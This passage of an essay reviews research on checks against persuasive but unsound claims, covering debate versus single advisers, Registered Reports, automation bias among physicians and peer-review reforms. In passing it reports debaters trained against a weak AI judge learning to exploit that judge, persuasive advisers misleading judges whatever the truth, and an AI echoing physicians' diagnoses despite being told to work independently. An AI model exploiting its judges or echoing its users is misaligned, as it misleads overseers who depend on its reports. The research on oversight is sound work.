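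Claims about AI progress need controls too. When OpenAI announced the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, many people took it as a sign that the company's unreleased model was a big step forward. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* argues that this conclusion requires evidence that earlier models could not have produced the disproof, and reports that a mathematician got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to reproduce it. The test is imperfect, because anyone who tries after the announcement knows that a counterexample exists. Still, it weakens the case that the unreleased model was a big step forward, though it doesn't affect whether the disproof is correct.

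### Accepting a study before its results

A persuasive author can choose which analysis to show after seeing which one came out well. Registered Reports prevent this by having peer reviewers assess a study before the data exist. Authors submit the question, the method and the planned analysis. If reviewers approve them, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the plan. Authors can still run other exploratory analyses, but they have to label them as unplanned.

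Reviewers who judge a study's plan before seeing its results can't be swayed by those results. The reviewers in Emerson and colleagues' study were less critical of the trial report in which the treatment worked, but under this format they would all have judged the same plan.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

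Researchers chose whether to use the Registered Report format, so Registered Reports and ordinary papers may have tested different kinds of hypotheses. Researchers might use the format for ideas they doubt and keep the safe ones for ordinary papers. More than half of the Registered Reports were replications, which people often run because they doubt the original finding. But only about half of the Registered Reports with original research found support for their hypotheses, so replications don't explain most of the gap between the two formats.

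Researchers are unlikely to have reached 96% just by choosing good hypotheses. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, would succeed only about 80% of the time. To reach 96%, researchers would need to be right almost every time and run much larger studies than psychologists usually do. More plausibly, many failed studies stayed unpublished or authors found a way to make the results positive. The comparison can't show how much each contributed, or how many of the ordinary papers were wrong.

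Under this format, authors must wait for reviews before they collect data. The wait can last months, which is difficult for a student with a deadline or a team studying an epidemic. The format also doesn't suit exploratory research or data that the authors have already seen. Reviewers don't check whether the authors collected the data honestly, and they can approve a bad method.

### Claims with no such check

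A theoretical physics paper can have errors that neither a proof checker nor an experiment will reveal. The journal Physics Letters B published an article based on original work by GPT-5. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim eventually concluded that the article was nonsense, as Woit reports in *Theoretical Physics Slop*. Formalising the equations of such a paper in Lean would only check that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, and the question is often whether the assumptions describe anything real. The journal's reviewers, like Oppenheim, had only their own judgement to rely on.

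The same is true of a claim that an AI system nobody has built will be dangerous or safe. Some smaller claims within such arguments can be tested. For example, the novice biology trial used laboratory work instead of an inference from written exams. But a successful test of one step does not verify the others, and advocates tend to offer the steps that are easy to test. A reviewer should therefore ask which untested step the conclusion depends on most.

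A reviewer can leave the work of gathering evidence for a check to whoever makes the claim. The reviewer of the forty-page report can send it back and ask for the test logs, the code and a set of controls, which a company with a sound system should be able to supply in days. A company may have an honest reason to refuse, such as a trade secret, so a refusal is not proof of a flaw. But the reviewer should then treat the failure calculation as unchecked, however good it looks.

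## Checks on the judging: opposing advocates, independent scores and prompts to doubt

If the company behind the forty-page report can't supply its test logs, nobody can test its claim, but the reviewer still has to recommend yes or no. The people who run the review can change how the reviewer judges the claim. For example, they can pay a critic to argue against the report or have several reviewers score it separately. These measures help only if they make reviewers better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones, rather than harsher on both.

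### Two advocates instead of one

In a debate, the judge hears an advocate for each answer. In the single-adviser setting, which papers call consultancy, the judge hears only one advocate, who may be arguing for the wrong answer. The reviewer of the forty-page report is in this setting, because only the company has made its case.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, compared debate between two opposing advocates with advice from a single adviser. They used questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens, each with a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Language models that had the story argued for the answers, and judges who couldn't read the story chose an answer. Both procedures lasted three rounds and gave the judge at most 900 words to read. The single adviser argued for the right answer half of the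 time, so always trusting it was no better than guessing.

| Judges | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In earlier work, people who could read the story got 89% of the hard questions right. The human judges did nearly as well from 900 words of argument. They also knew fairly well when they were right. They were at least 75% confident in their judgments on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those judgments were correct. Letting judges question the debaters did not improve the judges' accuracy.

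Khan and colleagues also varied the advocates' skill by having one model write several versions of each argument and another pick the most persuasive. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the selection helped the debater with the right answer more than the debater with the wrong one. With a single adviser, the selection helped wrong answers more, so judges became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive. The researchers suggest this may be because models trained on human approval already argue well for correct answers and so have more room to improve when they argue for wrong ones. All the judges in this part of the study were language models, so it doesn't show how people respond to more skilled advocates.

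The ban on reading the story is artificial, and the judges still had a small amount of real verification. When a debater quoted the story, software checked the quotation against the text and marked it as verified if it matched. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this tool a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story. In the invented case, a critic could quote the company's report but not its missing test logs, so judges would have less verified evidence for settling a debate about the failure calculation.

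The human judges most often chose wrongly because the debater with the right answer argued badly, usually by picking poor quotations. A weak critic can therefore make a bad report look better, because the reviewer may take the critic's failure to make a good objection as a sign that none exists.

### Debate about contested facts

In most real disputes, judges already have opinions and can look things up. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 members of the public to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half held sceptical ones. GPT-4o played the advocates and could cite reference sources. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

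The single adviser's overall effect was small because the help from right advice and the harm from wrong advice cancelled out. Rahman and colleagues' detailed results allow a calculation of how often judges sided with the adviser:

| Adviser's position | Sessions | Judge agreed beforehand | Judge agreed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 230 | 39% | 63% |

The adviser raised judges' agreement with its position by 22 percentage points when it was right and 24 when it was wrong, so its persuasiveness had almost nothing to do with whether it was right. After the session, judges accepted 63% of its wrong positions. Their first opinions were also better evidence of whether the adviser was right than their final ones. Judges were 1.6 times as likely to agree with a right position as with a wrong one before the session, and 1.3 times as likely afterwards.

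Judges with mainstream views changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of single-adviser sessions. Sceptical judges were more accurate after debate than after a single adviser (69.0% against 64.3%), but the gap could be due to chance. Debate made the judges' confidence more realistic, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after a single adviser. But always answering 50% would score 0.25, so even after debate the judges' stated confidence was only slightly more useful than no opinion.

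*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported experiments with 507 members of the public. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic passenger flight. Claude Opus 4.5 played both advocates. No text was hidden from the judges, so the advocates' only advantage was that the model knew more. By design, about half of the participants held a false general belief about their topic.

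Judges who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement, while those who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the percentages imply only about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the other, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be chance. The debate group also happened to start ten points lower, which left it more room to improve, and its final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

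Debate had mixed effects on the language models that served as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. The models could already answer most of the questions correctly, which may be why they gained much less than Khan and colleagues' model judges, which had no access to the story.

Carro and colleagues also told models to hold a true or false belief about each topic before reading the debate. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. But Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some of the false beliefs, and its overall accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. GPT-4o also improved significantly. The paper's title is therefore too broad for AI models, but a developer who wants to replace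 human judges with a model should first test that model.

### When the exchange adds little

Debate could help simply because the judge sees the case for both answers, even if the advocates' replies add nothing. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* by showing model judges two separate single-adviser transcripts, one for each answer. Much of debate's lead over the single adviser disappeared, though they still found signs that models trained to win debates wrote stronger and more informative arguments. The reviewer of the forty-page report may therefore only need to commission a short report arguing that the system is unsafe, without a series of replies.

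Sometimes seeing both arguments does not help judges either. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested people on hard reading questions in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. The judges, who had not read the full text, saw an argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, both written by people who knew the text. The arguments did not improve accuracy, but short extracts from the text did. In a follow-up, adding a second round of counter-arguments made no difference. These results suggest that the verified quotations explain much of the benefit in Khan and colleagues' study.

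Carro and colleagues review earlier experiments that show further limits of debate. When the judge has the same information as the debaters, debate does not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. It helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In another experiment, debaters trained against a weaker model judge became more accurate at mathematical reasoning but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. None of these experiments tested obfuscated arguments, whose flaws the honest debater can't locate.

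### A warning for doctors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that flawed advice lowered doctors' scores. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the same researchers (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) then tested a warning on 72 physicians with AI training. They gave each physician six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which the physicians could consult or ignore, and planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations.

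Half of the physicians, chosen at random, also received a two-part warning. The first part was information about ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests. The second was a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average of ratings by three language models from different families. Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning of the warned physicians 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

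The trial is good evidence that a warning can help, because it randomised physicians and measured the quality of their diagnoses. The size of the benefit is uncertain, since the interval runs from almost nothing to about 14 points. The average also combines cases with sound advice and cases with flawed advice. If all of the gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on those. But the physicians may have gained more on the flawed cases and lost something on the others by distrusting good advice.

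The traffic light gave physicians evidence about each recommendation, beyond a general reminder to be careful. A red light meant that checks by three other models had cast doubt on the recommendation. The warning's value depends on how often it is right. The researchers planted the errors, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than ChatGPT's own mistakes, which they may share because companies train their models on similar text. A green light on a shared mistake would make things worse. Hospitals should therefore test such a warning on errors the system makes on its own before relying on it.

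### Answering before the machine does

If people tend to accept a machine's suggestions, it seems sensible to have them write down their own answer first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this on 70 US physicians using a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis of a case before answering. The other group answered first, gave the AI the case and their answers, and could then revise them. In both groups, the AI compared its diagnoses with the physician's.

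Physicians averaged 75% without AI, 82% when they answered before seeing its analysis and 85% when they saw the analysis first. The last two scores did not differ significantly. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Answering first took about a minute longer per case on average, or a minute and a half among those who followed the instructions.

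GPT-4 alone scored nearly 90%, and Everett and colleagues planted no errors in its advice, so physicians who relied on it more were likely to score better. The trial therefore doesn't show whether answering before seeing the AI's advice protects physicians when that advice is wrong. After physicians saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases but fell in 8%, even though its advice was generally good.

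The AI also deferred to the physicians. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it hadn't, although it was instructed to work independently. A physician who thinks the AI has confirmed a diagnosis may only be seeing their own answer repeated. The AI should therefore analyse the case before it sees the physician's answer, even if the physician answers first.

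Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the same change on 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right, so answering first did not make them better at judging it. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. They took no longer than the others.

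People can abandon a correct answer even after committing to it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer only 64.6% of the time. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they took its advice 64.3% of the time.

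Methods that force people to think did slightly better in a study of lay participants. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that such methods, including answering before seeing the AI's advice, reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But participants least liked the designs that worked best, which would make those designs hard to introduce in a busy clinic.

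People who reject a wrong suggestion also often fail to find the right answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined a form of assistance called Top-2 on questions where the AI had low confidence. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, people who rejected it got only 28.9% of the questions right, compared with 22.0% for those who adopted it.

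### Keeping judgments separate

An organisation can also avoid asking anyone to weigh the machine's advice. In a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge a case independently, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared this with ordinary AI advice by re-analysing ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. Four of the datasets were medical, and included dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions and experienced doctors' detection of growths during colonoscopy.

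If people are right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and all errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

ha + h²(1 − a) + ah(1 − h)

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees. For example, if people are right 70% of the time and the AI 77%, the procedure is right about 81% of the time, more often than either alone.

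In the real data, where errors were not independent, the procedure beat AI advice by an average of 4.45 points and was at least slightly better in all ten datasets. Berger and colleagues attribute the gain to how people respond to advice. When the AI was right and disagreed with their first answer, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people kept their own correct answers 80% of the time, but a second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time.

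People given advice adopted correct answers 34% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 1.7. The physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* adopted correct answers 64% of the time and wrong ones 35%, a ratio of 1.8. They adopted advice much more readily, but were hardly better at telling good advice from bad.

The procedure also lets more of the AI's mistakes through. It was 11.9 points less accurate than people with AI advice when the AI was wrong, but 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right. If those figures held for other systems, the procedure would be more accurate overall whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. In these datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time. But a hospital that cares most about rare, serious AI errors could reasonably prefer to show doctors the advice and let them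 reject it.

The second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, which is considerable extra work. Berger and colleagues suggest that senior staff could take this role. They calculated the results from judgments people had made separately in earlier studies, and doctors might behave differently if they knew a colleague would settle disagreements.

Several people can also hear the same arguments and judge them separately. Carro and colleagues combined the answers of human judges who had read a debate. Weighted voting, which gives confident judges more weight, raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the question after the debate barely changed the judges' accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after). In panels of three copies of one AI model, forcing a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Minority judges switched from a right answer to a wrong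 one more often than from a wrong answer to the right one, although this reversed in panels of different models.

Discussion can still help if people answer alone first. In Navajas and colleagues' 2018 experiment on a live audience of more than 5,000, people estimated quantities alone and then discussed them in groups of five. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. In the Delphi method, participants answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. Rowe and Wright's 1999 review found that Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Many participants in such studies were students, so the benefit for expert panels is less certain.

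At a minimum, grant panels should record everyone's scores before anyone sees a colleague's, because reviewers in Teplitskiy and colleagues' experiment often moved their scores even toward invented ones. The panel can then at least see how much the discussion changed its ranking.

### Older prompts to doubt

**Devil's advocates.** A group can appoint one member to attack whatever the others favour. In a laboratory study of business decisions, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) found that groups with a devil's advocate made recommendations that raters judged better than those of consensus groups, but the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their decisions. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found that a person who sincerely disagreed stimulated better thinking than someone playing the role. Listeners can discount an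 appointed critic, who would have objected to anything. The criticism counts as evidence only if it identifies a specific flaw, which is why reviewers searching for defeaters in a safety case look for doubts about particular steps.

**Considering the opposite.** Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) asked people with strong views on the death penalty to evaluate studies for and against it. Asking them to be fair and unbiased did not help, but asking whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed the other way removed most of the bias. The reviewer of the forty-page report could likewise ask whether the test method would have seemed adequate if it had shown that the system was dangerous.

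This method has also worked on experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) took a used car to 60 German car mechanics and dealers, mentioned a high or a low price and asked for a valuation. Valuations were about 1,000 marks higher after the high price than after the low one. When the researchers first asked why the mentioned price might be wrong, the gap shrank to about 350 marks.

Asking for too many reasons can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable. Because it was hard to think of ten, they seem to have concluded that there were few good alternatives. This is the same mistake as trusting a text because it is easy to read. A reviewer should probably look for two or three serious objections instead of a long list.

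In a premortem, a method popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why. Supporters often say that this improves people's ability to identify the reasons for future outcomes by 30%. The figure comes from Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), who found that people give more reasons for an event when they imagine that it has definitely happened. They did not measure whether those reasons were correct. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked students to evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic and found that a premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising it did. Lower confidence is useful if the plan is bad, but a sound plan would probably lose support too. The experiment didn't test whether the students became better at telling good plans from bad ones.

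Intelligence agencies teach analysts a method called **analysis of competing hypotheses**. Analysts list all the plausible explanations, compare each piece of evidence with every explanation, and prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it. In principle, this is close to asking for a likelihood ratio.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, tested the method by giving 50 intelligence analysts a probability problem with known correct answers. Half used the method, which they had recently learned, and the others worked however they liked. The trained analysts were better at assessing which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate. A companion study of the analysts' written work found that those using the method did not follow all its steps and that the method may have increased inconsistency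 and error.

Simple arithmetic improved the analysts' accuracy much more. Many gave probabilities that did not add up to 100% across a complete set of possibilities. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to total 100% and then averaged several analysts' answers, the average error fell by 61%. This takes no extra effort from the analysts, but they have to work separately.

### Reforms to peer review

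*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review by Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, covered 22 reports of randomised trials. Adding a statistical reviewer improved the final manuscripts by 0.58 standard deviations, a moderate effect (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98). This rests on two trials, both at a Spanish medical journal.

Telling reviewers that authors would learn their names improved review quality slightly, by 0.14 standard deviations, and roughly halved the odds that reviewers would recommend rejection. If reviewers became more lenient because they feared offending authors, more bad papers could get through. Hiding authors' names from reviewers had no detectable effect on review quality or rejections, and giving reviewers a checklist did not improve the final manuscripts.

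These trials mostly scored reviews or manuscripts for quality. A well-written review can still miss a fatal flaw, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a lower false acceptance rate.

Horbach and Halffman (2019), in *The ability of different peer review procedures to flag problematic publications*, used retractions instead. They gathered the review procedures of 361 journals, which had published 833,172 articles and retracted 670, or about 8 in every 10,000. Journals that hid authors' names from reviewers tended to have fewer retractions. The trials found no such benefit, but each was too small to detect an effect on something as rare as a retraction.

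A low retraction rate could mean either that a journal's reviewers catch bad papers or that its editors are reluctant to retract them. Journals also choose their own procedures, so those that hide names may differ from others in field, budget or carefulness. For judging what a journal would gain by changing its procedure, the comparison is therefore much weaker evidence than a trial.

### Telling experts what to look for

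Reviewers who are told only to be critical have to guess what might be wrong. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead asked 13 experts to look specifically for similarities with existing work in 50 research proposals written by AI systems. The experts found that 24% of the proposals paraphrased the method of an existing paper step by step or borrowed heavily from one, without acknowledging the source. Automatic plagiarism detectors did poorly at finding these sources.

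Experts given a different instruction had earlier been more favourable to AI. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked language-processing researchers to rate ideas for novelty and other qualities. On average, the researchers rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than those of human experts. An expert can call an idea novel because it is new to them, but they have to search the literature to find its source.

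The two studies used different proposals and experts, so the instruction may not fully explain why their results differ. With 50 proposals, the true share of heavily borrowed ones could be anywhere from about 13% to 38%. Experts told to look for copying may also see it in ordinary resemblance. Gupta and Pruthi guarded against this by asking the original papers' authors to confirm each case, though those authors may be inclined to recognise their own ideas. A stronger test would give the same proposals to two randomly chosen groups of experts and tell only one group to look for copying.

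The instruction probably worked because it led the experts to a check they could do. Anyone can compare a proposal with a suspected source, and the result doesn't depend on how well the proposal is written. In the invented case, the company's regulator could tell the reviewer that past reports have often left failed runs out of the failure calculation, so the reviewer would know to count the runs in the tables first. But a reviewer who looks for the named flaw may pay less attention to other flaws.

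### How the checks compare for experts

The table ranks the checks by the strength of the evidence that they improve experts' judgments. Randomised trials and studies using tasks with known right answers count for more.

| Check | Evidence from experts | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Combining independent judgments | Better accuracy among doctors and intelligence analysts, mostly from re-analysed data | More staff time; more machine errors get through when a second person settles disagreements |
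| Warnings about specific advice | One randomised trial of 72 physicians, with a gain of 7.6 points | May reassure doctors about mistakes that the warning system shares |
| Adding a statistical reviewer | Two randomised trials at one journal, which measured the quality of manuscripts | Takes up scarce specialists' time |
| Considering the opposite | One experiment with car experts, which cut the effect of a suggested price by about two-thirds | Backfires if people must list many reasons |
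| Naming the flaw to look for | 13 experts and 50 proposals, without a comparison group | May distract from other flaws |
| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | No overall gain among physicians; less agreement with right and wrong advice among radiologists | Correct advice rejected; up to a minute and a half more per case |
| Devil's advocate | Mostly student groups | Less satisfaction with the decision |
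| Debate | Lay judges and language models only | Needs a capable opponent; about 11 minutes per judgment in the COVID-19 study |
| Premortem | Mostly students, and measures of confidence | May lower confidence in good plans |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | No gain among 50 intelligence analysts | Extra work; possibly more inconsistent judgments |

Debate has some of the best evidence from lay people, but it ranks low because the experiments had no expert judges. Experts' knowledge of the subject should help them spot a bad argument. But experts also tend to be confident, and Carro and colleagues found slightly larger gains among judges who were less confident beforehand, though that difference could be chance. An experiment could test whether debate helps experts by having engineers judge safety reports with planted errors, some with an opposing report and some without.
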